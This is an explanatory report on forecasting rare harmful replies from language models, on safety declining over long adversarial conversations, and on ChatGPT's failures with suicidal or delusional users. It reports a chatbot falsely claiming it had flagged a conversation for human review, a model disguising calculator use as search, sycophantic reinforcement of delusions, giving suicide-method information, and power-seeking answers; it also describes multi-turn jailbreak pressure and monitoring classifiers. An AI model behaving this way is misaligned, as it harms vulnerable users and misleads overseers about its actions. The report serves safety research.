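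In a smaller experiment that came closer to the real question, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained the key word for the substance. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 1.5), compared with 0.47 (a factor of about three) when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst query's risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. That would give developers a useful warning in most such cases, but the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

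The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They then measured how likely the same model was, under each prompt, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they combined answers to ten questions into one score, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an error of 5.6 points compared with 7.3 for the method.

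The line depends on only ten queries, so a different random test can give a noticeably different forecast. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error in worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random tests roughly halved the error, which suggests that the random choice of test queries caused about half of it. A developer usually has only one test set, so cannot average. Jones and colleagues gave no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, so a developer would not know which ones to distrust.

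Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why the forecasts tend to be too high. The usual rule treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that. The rule therefore overestimates how common extreme scores are.

### Real prompts and missing kinds of query

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments were set up so that this was true. In practice, people find new uses for a chatbot, and attackers change their wording after a refusal. Jones and colleagues did not test either case. Attackers who adapt would probably make the forecast too low, since adaptive rewriting worked much better than fixed disguises in Franco's tests.

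Even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss an entire kind of query. Suppose one style of jailbreak makes up one query in 10,000 and works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about nine. The top ten scores in the test would then come only from ordinary queries, and the line through them could be perfectly straight and still be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that changing the forecasting formula cannot solve this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

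The test of the forecast used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the prediction, using the median of 200 random draws. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

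These numbers make the method look worse than it would in a typical application, because 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest test Jones and colleagues used, and the factors are for each model's least favourable deployment size. The direction of the error is more worrying. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high, perhaps because a single language model wrote all the queries about each substance from the same instructions. Real users are more varied, so a test is more likely to miss something important.

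With other risk scores and 5,000 WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts were mostly too high. They tentatively attribute this to scores levelling off near a maximum while the forecast line keeps rising. The size and direction of the error depend on the behaviour and the model, so a developer can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin.

One proposal is to fine-tune the model until its failures fit the forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced a small model's squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed its other behaviour. An earlier version of the training produced models whose failures were easy to forecast, but they replied mostly in asterisks and were useless as chatbots.

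### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

The other weak point is the reliance on one fixed sentence. A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the probability of one sentence may be a poor guide to the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues make this criticism and offer a way to measure the whole range of harmful replies with less compute. They used it for the estimates on reworded requests described earlier.

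Their method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the difference. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a reply. The estimate for a query is the average, over all sampled replies, of

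(probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Angell and colleagues report that this method matches ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They can estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 replies, where ordinary sampling would produce no harmful reply about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own systems, but outside researchers cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a different estimator and suggests using the estimator's results as inputs to the forecast of Jones and colleagues.

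Angell and colleagues also tried forecasting from their own estimates. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a 30% test set and a 70% deployment set, and predicted how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and nearly all of the 309 original requests must have had rewordings in both. Forecasting for a deployment thousands of times larger, with new requests, would be much harder.

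*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour in newer commercial models using only their replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that come closest to producing the unwanted behaviour, generates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three stages, the estimated probability of the behaviour is one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to measure how often the models produce extremely long replies. The prompts were artificial, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in deployment.

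### Forecasts checked against ChatGPT traffic

Nobody appears to have published a test of Jones and colleagues' forecast on production traffic. OpenAI has tested a different kind of forecast on its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. A language model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast, without extrapolating, and compared it with the rate in real conversations after release.

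OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor between versions, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates barely changed.

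The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product exactly.

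These results are encouraging for fairly common failures, but they don't extend to the rare ones that Jones and colleagues wanted to predict. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include extra risky conversations and then correct for the excess, as importance sampling does with replies.

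## Safety in conversations of about 100 messages

The chance of a harmful reply can change as a conversation goes on, but multi-turn safety tests commonly stop after three to ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user pursue one forbidden request for about 100 messages. They tracked the safe-response rate, which is the share of the model's replies at a given point in the conversation that a judge labels safe.

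### Two sets of conversations

Salmani and Lewis tested three open models: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. They gave each model two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician, such as medication doses, and one for dangerous information about building weapons. They did not publish the exact wording, to limit misuse. A second copy of the model under test played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. The researchers instructed this copy to keep pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

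"Depth" here means a message's position in the conversation. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the user's later messages are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

In the first experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two alternative answers to each of those, and so on. The number of branches doubled with every message and reached 2,048 at depth 11, where the researchers stopped because of the computation required. They built ten such trees, each from a different random seed, for every pairing of model and request. The search, which Salmani and Lewis call exhaustive, covers every branch of the tree but only a tiny fraction of what the model could have written.

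The second experiment dropped branching so that the conversations could run longer. The two copies took turns until depth 101, in 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request (50 for each of 50 seeds), for a total of 15,000 conversations and 765,000 replies.

### How far the safe-response rate fell

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 (6th reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
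|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Across the six rows, the average rate fell from 96% to 49% within six replies, then to just over 30% during the next 45. Most of this decline would have shown up in a test of five or six turns, but none of it in a test of single requests.

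The first-reply figures are the least precise. Each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees, so 90% means 18 out of 20. A model with a true safe-response rate of 86% would have a 5% chance of giving 20 safe replies. The published results for the long conversations repeat these first-reply figures, so Salmani and Lewis presumably reused them. The figures at greater depths are based on far more replies, but all 2,048 sixth replies in a tree descend from the same two first replies, so they provide less information than 2,048 separate conversations would. These limitations don't undermine the main result, because safe-response rates fall by 39 to 57 points by depth 11.

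The judge is a bigger worry, because Llama Guard's mistakes might become more common as conversations get longer. Wrongly flagging a fixed share of harmless replies would lower the rate at every depth, including the first, so it could not produce a decline. But if Llama Guard reads the whole conversation, the harmful material that has built up could lead it to label a harmless late reply unsafe. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this possibility and mention comparing scores with and without the earlier conversation, but they give no figures. They did not use a second judge or check the labels by hand.

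All three models also gave safe replies less often to the medical request than to the weapons request at both later depths. Medical advice has a wide grey area, and an "unsafe" reply about a dose may be one a pharmacist would give. Gemma's 15% therefore doesn't mean that 85% of its last replies were dangerous. Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is, and Salmani and Lewis say they only set out to show that it can occur.

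### Accumulated risk and a falling rate

A long conversation would be risky even if the safe-response rate stayed constant. Suppose every reply had a 95% chance of being safe, whatever came before it. The chance that all 51 replies were safe would be 0.95^51, or 7%, and the average conversation would contain two or three unsafe replies. The 51st reply would still have a 95% chance of being safe. Salmani and Lewis measured the rate at each depth separately, so the drop they found means that later replies were more likely to be unsafe, and the growing number of replies can't explain it.

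The safe-response rate could fall this way without refusals gradually weakening, because unsafe replies might persist once they start. Suppose that, at every point in the conversation, an unsafe reply follows a safe one 16% of the time, and a safe reply follows an unsafe one 7% of the time. A model that has just refused would then be as likely to refuse again at the fiftieth reply as at the second. Starting from 96%, the safe-response rate would be 48% at the sixth reply and 30% at the 51st, very close to the measured averages. The rate levels off at 7/(7 + 16), or 30%, because by then as many conversations are returning to safe replies as are leaving them.

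The averages alone cannot distinguish gradual erosion from a constant risk of starting a run of unsafe replies. The constant-risk calculation uses numbers chosen to fit, and its average would level off by about the twentieth reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a decline that continues near the end. So some erosion, or some difference between conversations, probably contributes as well. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests record the time to the first unsafe reply and how often a model recovers, which would help settle the question.

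### Safer messages from the user, worse replies from the model

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages, to check whether the decline occurred because the user got better at attacking. Many of the early messages were unsafe. After depth 30 to 40, about half or more were safe for most of the remaining conversation, while the model's safe-response rate stayed lower and dropped further near the end.

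Replies became less safe as the messages just before them became safer. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that replies depend on the history of the conversation, not only on the latest message. They caution that a classifier can rate a message as harmless even when it serves a harmful goal. For example, a short request for more detail is harmless by itself, but after 40 messages about a weapon, it is a request for more detail about the weapon.

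The conversation history could therefore affect the model's replies in two ways. It tells the model what a vague message refers to, which any useful chatbot needs, and it might also make the model less likely to refuse. A test could separate these effects by keeping the user's messages, replacing the model's earlier harmful replies with refusals, and checking whether the next reply changes. Salmani and Lewis did not run such a test, and they say their experiments do not isolate a cause.

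### Earlier concessions and agreement with the user

The preferred explanation is that when the model gives in to a harmful request, its response stays in the context window and makes it more likely to give in again. If the assistant has already answered six harmful questions, the most natural continuation of the text is an answer to the seventh.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were more likely to break a rule of conduct later in a conversation if their first reply had broken it. The study's code of conduct forbids, for example, unsolicited flattery, invented personal experiences and tactics for prolonging a conversation. A simulated user that didn't know the rules continued 270 conversations with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini models for three more exchanges. The models broke a given rule in a later reply 82.4% of the time when the first reply had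 broken it, compared with 45.9% when it had not.

The gap doesn't prove that the first violation caused the later ones, because some opening messages invite more flattery and would produce more violations at every turn anyway. The trend within each group is more informative. With a user who applied no deliberate pressure, the violation rate after a clean start rose modestly, from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth, while the rate after a bad start stayed between 67% and 70%.

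*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives a formula for how many harmless tokens a model will produce before its output turns harmful. The formula treats pieces of text as vectors, lists of numbers that encode meaning. The output turns harmful sooner if earlier content points in the same direction as the harmful output, and later if it points away. The formula got the timing right in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than the 13 it would have got right by always predicting that the output would turn harmful immediately.

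Another possible explanation is that models come to agree with the user. Salmani and Lewis cite earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions tend to adopt and keep positions that users introduce. Huang and colleagues cite research in which models often came round to the user's view under sustained pressure. This would help explain why results were worse for the medical request, since it is easier to argue that a dose is reasonable than that a weapon is. But a different threshold in the judge would produce the same pattern, and nobody has tested agreement separately in these conversations.

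### Fading instructions

As a conversation grows, the developer's instructions in the system prompt make up a smaller share of the model's input. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that linked a model's loss of its assigned character to a drop in its attention to the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the same work as finding significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between two copies of LLaMA-2-70B.

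A model can become safer as its instructions fade if those instructions were pushing it towards harm. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned seven models the roles of fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000, and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds with them. The models gradually lost their characters and returned to their default behaviour. This happened faster when the user set ordinary tasks than when the user interviewed the character.

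The same fading of instructions may explain part of Salmani and Lewis's result. Their simulated user was also a model, assigned the role of a persistent adversary. If that role faded over 100 messages, the user's messages would become safer regardless of the replies, while the model under test would still have the whole harmful conversation in its context window. Fading instructions explain the findings about the user's messages fairly well but those about the model's replies less well, because the model's refusals come mainly from training and should not need a system prompt.

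Using two copies of one model adds another complication. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. A person might get bored, change the subject or leave, which would break up a pattern that two copies could keep going.

### Drift from the trained character

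Training also gives a chatbot a default character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for that character inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded average activations while each model played 275 different roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and again while it behaved normally. Their "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average across roles to the average for normal behaviour. A model's position along this axis measures how closely the model currently resembles its default character.

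They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the default when helping with coding and writing. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though no one was attempting a jailbreak. All three models drifted this way, with three different models playing the user.

Position on the axis is only loosely related to safety. In a separate test, the first message assigned a role and the second asked a harmful question. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the default assistant character, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

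One of Lu and colleagues' own results counts against this as an explanation for a decline over 100 messages. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. They conclude that the position depends mostly on that message rather than on the model's previous position. In one example, Qwen accepted a criminal role and answered harmful questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

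If drift works that way, safer messages should have pulled back the models in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, but they didn't, or not enough. Both results can still be true, because the latest message depends on the conversation that led to it, and because the simulated user never gave up its goal for something harmless. Drift also concerns the model's character, which only partly determines whether a reply is harmful.

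Lu and colleagues' best evidence that character affects safety comes from an intervention they call activation capping. It keeps the position on the axis from falling below a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If the position is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v, which raises the position to 5. With τ set near the assistant's typical position, capping cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

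Those jailbreaks were single prompts. Lu and colleagues tested capping on long conversations only in a few case studies, in which they replayed the same user messages with capping and got safer replies. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, and they did not test any frontier models.

### Long conversations without pressure

In Salmani and Lewis's design, every extra message also pushed towards the harmful goal. They do not claim that length alone caused the decline. Separating the effect of length from that of repeated pressure requires a long, harmless conversation that ends with a harmful request.

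Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each of their role-playing models' dialogues at ten points, from no rounds to more than 100, and inserted test questions at each point. Some questions were harmful and others only sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The models refused harmful questions more often at every later point than at the start. The judge's decisions about refusals matched a human reader's in 98% of the cases checked.

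Much of this improvement occurred because the assigned characters had initially made the models more willing to answer harmful questions, and that willingness faded along with the character. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary chatbot gets safer with use. But over dialogues of 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, refusal rates moved towards those of the same models without a character, with nothing like the collapse seen under sustained pressure. In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more harmless questions as the conversation went on.

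*When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports less consistent results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. As large amounts of padding lengthened the agents' context, refusal rates changed unpredictably and rose significantly in some models. More refusals do not always make an agent safer, because one that refuses halfway through a task may already have gathered information or taken steps towards the harmful goal.

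*Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model's replies move from those of a reference model at each turn. In its experiments, this distance fluctuated around a stable level, although it is usually expected to keep growing as errors build up. That would fit the quick fall and slower decline in Salmani and Lewis's data, but this distance does not measure harm.

These results suggest that length alone is a weak explanation for safety incidents. The content of the conversation seems to matter more, and ten messages about a weapon should worry a developer more than 100 about recipes.

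### Escalating questions about medicine

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models over much shorter conversations. The researchers based harmful requests on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association and had language models turn these requests into Japanese conversations that gradually escalate. The test set contains 2,345 conversations of three turns each. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores.

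Across 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The decline resembles the early part of Salmani and Lewis's curve, but the questions also changed between turns. In Liu and colleagues' example, the first question is a harmless academic one and only the last is openly harmful. Some of the decline would therefore have occurred even if each question had been sent in a new session, a comparison that Liu and colleagues did not report.

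The differences between models are more useful. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9 on all three turns, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed between 8 and 9. Several models specialised for medicine fell below 4 by the third turn. Two of those were general Qwen3 models with extra medical training, which lowered the average score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

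So a steep decline is not inevitable, at least over three turns. The decline seems to depend on training. A company that adapts a general model for its own use may weaken the original safeguards without noticing. Liu and colleagues did not test longer conversations, where they say the trend might differ.

### Newer models in real conversations

Huang and colleagues tested models from September 2026. Besides the simulated conversations, they used 229 real ones from WildChat, each two to five turns long. In each of these, ChatGPT's first reply had followed the researchers' code of conduct but a later one had broken it. At every turn, they gave the model the real conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies, and the model wrote its own reply. A "check" is one rule applied to one conversation, and it fails if any of the model's replies breaks the rule.

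The table's last column gives the failure rate expected from two independent replies if each failed as often as replies to opening messages did. Every conversation had at least two replies.

| Model | Opening messages | Real conversations | Two independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 49.0% |
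| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% | 63.9% |

Most models failed more checks in conversations than on opening messages, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to each check covering several replies. For every model in the table except Claude-Opus-4.6, the increase is smaller than checking one extra independent reply would have produced at a constant failure rate, so it alone doesn't show that these models' behaviour worsened over time. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different messages and a different mix of rules. Claude-Opus-4.6 failed mainly by imitating casual human speech and by flattering the user.

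These failures are also much milder than giving instructions for a weapon, and five turns is far fewer than 51. Luz de Araujo and colleagues calculate that their dialogues of just over 100 rounds were longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in WildChat. Conversations of that length are presumably more common in products built for companionship or long projects.

Anthropic reports from multi-turn tests in its system cards that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than its predecessors did. This could matter a good deal if early concessions make later ones more likely. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm. This similarity does not show how either model would respond to a fiftieth attempt.

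The right safeguard depends on the cause. If harmful replies persist because earlier ones remain in the model's context, clearing the context should restore much of the original safety. A limit on conversation length clears it automatically. If the main problem is the user's persistence, a fresh session helps only until the user tries again. Salmani and Lewis suggest that safeguards look for repeated pursuit of the same harmful goal, add up the risk across turns and respond more strongly when the user keeps trying. OpenAI already uses safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. These summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

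## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations with vulnerable users

In the experiments with 100-message conversations, a simulated user kept pressing for a forbidden answer. Most people who talk to ChatGPT at length aren't trying to get past its safeguards, but some are suicidal, delusional or badly isolated. The evidence about them comes mainly from lawsuits, a few transcripts and OpenAI's statements.

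### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Their evidence includes Adam's chat logs.

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November. By their account, ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively until January 2025, when it began giving him information about suicide methods. They say it later discouraged him several times from telling his parents how he felt, though it also repeatedly advised him to seek help. If this is right, the safeguards still worked some of the time but had repeated, serious failures.

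The Raines also blame OpenAI's decisions. They allege that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and nobody acted on the flags, and that before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, the company removed a rule that ended conversations about suicide.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in a court filing in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements to ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI added that he had found information about suicide elsewhere and had avoided some warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. But suicidal teenagers may well hide why they are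 asking, so a safeguard meant for them has to allow for that.

ChatGPT could have made 100 referrals and still have done what the Raines allege. If it replied safely to 95% of a user's messages about suicide, it would give about five unsafe replies for every 100 safe ones. The court would need to know what the other replies contained and what effect they had.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the case with eleven others so the courts could handle their shared questions together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

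A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, whereas someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. Several of the families had listed the alleged defects in a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, encouragement to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability. Nearly all of these could prolong a conversation, so the families are suing partly over the length of the conversations.

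### OpenAI's statement on long interactions

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. It refers to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises but doesn't name Adam. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. If someone expresses suicidal intent, the model should direct them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Classifiers also block some replies that violate this training, with stricter settings for minors and people who are not logged in.

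OpenAI then acknowledged that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it wrote, ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that violates the safeguards. The Raines describe a similar pattern.

OpenAI's admission matters because the company can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher. It also agrees in direction with Salmani and Lewis's results, which came from small open models under constant pressure. But OpenAI gave no failure rates and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears. Its wording would fit a drop in safe replies from 99.9% to either 99.5% or 60%.

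According to the statement, classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked, and ChatGPT could miss forms of distress other than self-harm. OpenAI's example is a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions.

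THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent. Without that ability, though, the model would have no record that a user had expressed suicidal intent the day before. OpenAI said it was researching ways to retain such warnings across chats.

### Allan Brooks's million words

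Allan Brooks is a plaintiff in another of the coordinated cases. In May 2025, ChatGPT drew him into nearly a month of delusions, and the transcripts run to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied them in full with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT also told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die.

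ChatGPT urged Brooks to act on these beliefs by reporting the supposed weaknesses to the National Security Agency and other government bodies, and it encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. Brooks was not asking for anything a chatbot would normally refuse. A safety test for forbidden instructions could have passed many of these replies, because the danger came from repeatedly treating a false belief as true.

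Once ChatGPT had treated a discovery as real, the error was hard to undo because each reply fed into the next. A friend who has been away for a week can come back and question what is happening, but ChatGPT had no such break from the conversation. Brooks also had a reason to keep returning to it.

Adler also tested whether software could have spotted the problem. He ran parts of the transcripts through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for studying how chatbots affect users' emotional well-being. In one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. They also repeatedly flagged replies that reinforced his delusions. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it was using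 these classifiers on ChatGPT.

The 85% figure needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary chats, because ChatGPT also agrees with users often in harmless conversations, such as when it helps them fix a spreadsheet. The figure would be a strong warning if the classifier marked 20% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary chats, but a weak one if it marked 70%.

Even an imperfect classifier becomes more useful as a conversation grows, because it has more messages to judge. Suppose a classifier marks 20% of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations and 85% in delusional ones, and the system raises an alert when more than half of 20 messages are marked. If the marks were independent, about one ordinary conversation in 1,800 would trigger the alert, and the alert would miss about one delusional conversation in 4,000. In practice the marks would cluster, so the system would make more errors. Even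 one false alarm per 1,800 ordinary conversations is a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users. That rate might be acceptable if the alert only made the next reply more cautious, but not if it suspended the account.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would escalate the matter internally. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

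None of this had any basis, because ChatGPT could not send a conversation for human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler. The model had written the kind of reply that a helpful system with those abilities might give. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

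Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that this was a serious report and asked for the safety or legal team, but the next reply was a general message about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. His third attempt was also unsuccessful. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI gets an enormous number of questions and that many support workers are not equipped to help someone in crisis.

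These failures also affect what OpenAI can learn from its users. Someone who believed ChatGPT's assurances would have had no reason to write to the company, and someone who did write might have received advice about settings, so OpenAI could fail to count the incident in either case. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe them honestly, which seems an easy way to fix at least the false reports.

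Brooks later said that he felt deeply betrayed by the technology and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Changes since August 2025

In an August statement, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it introduced the following month. It also said it would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. This routing helps only if the system recognises the distress, and the reasoning model still receives the earlier conversation as input.

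In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to handle mental health conversations better. The Decoder reports how often the model's replies followed OpenAI's rules in the company's own tests before and after the update. The table's last column shows the corresponding fall in replies that broke the rules.

| Subject of the test | Before | After | Fall in rule-breaking replies |
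|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

These are large improvements, although 9% of the replies about suicide still broke the rules. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than most in the table.

OpenAI's most direct claim about length is that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. What this means depends on whether the figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no bad reply, one in twenty contained at least one. If 95% of individual replies were good, and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 sensitive replies would be free of bad ones. OpenAI also gave no matching figure for short conversations, so the claim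 doesn't show whether reliability still fell with length.

Outsiders have little means of checking these numbers. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and notes the company's warning that future measurements may not be comparable. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's broader concern that AI companies are more inclined to publish favourable analyses of themselves.

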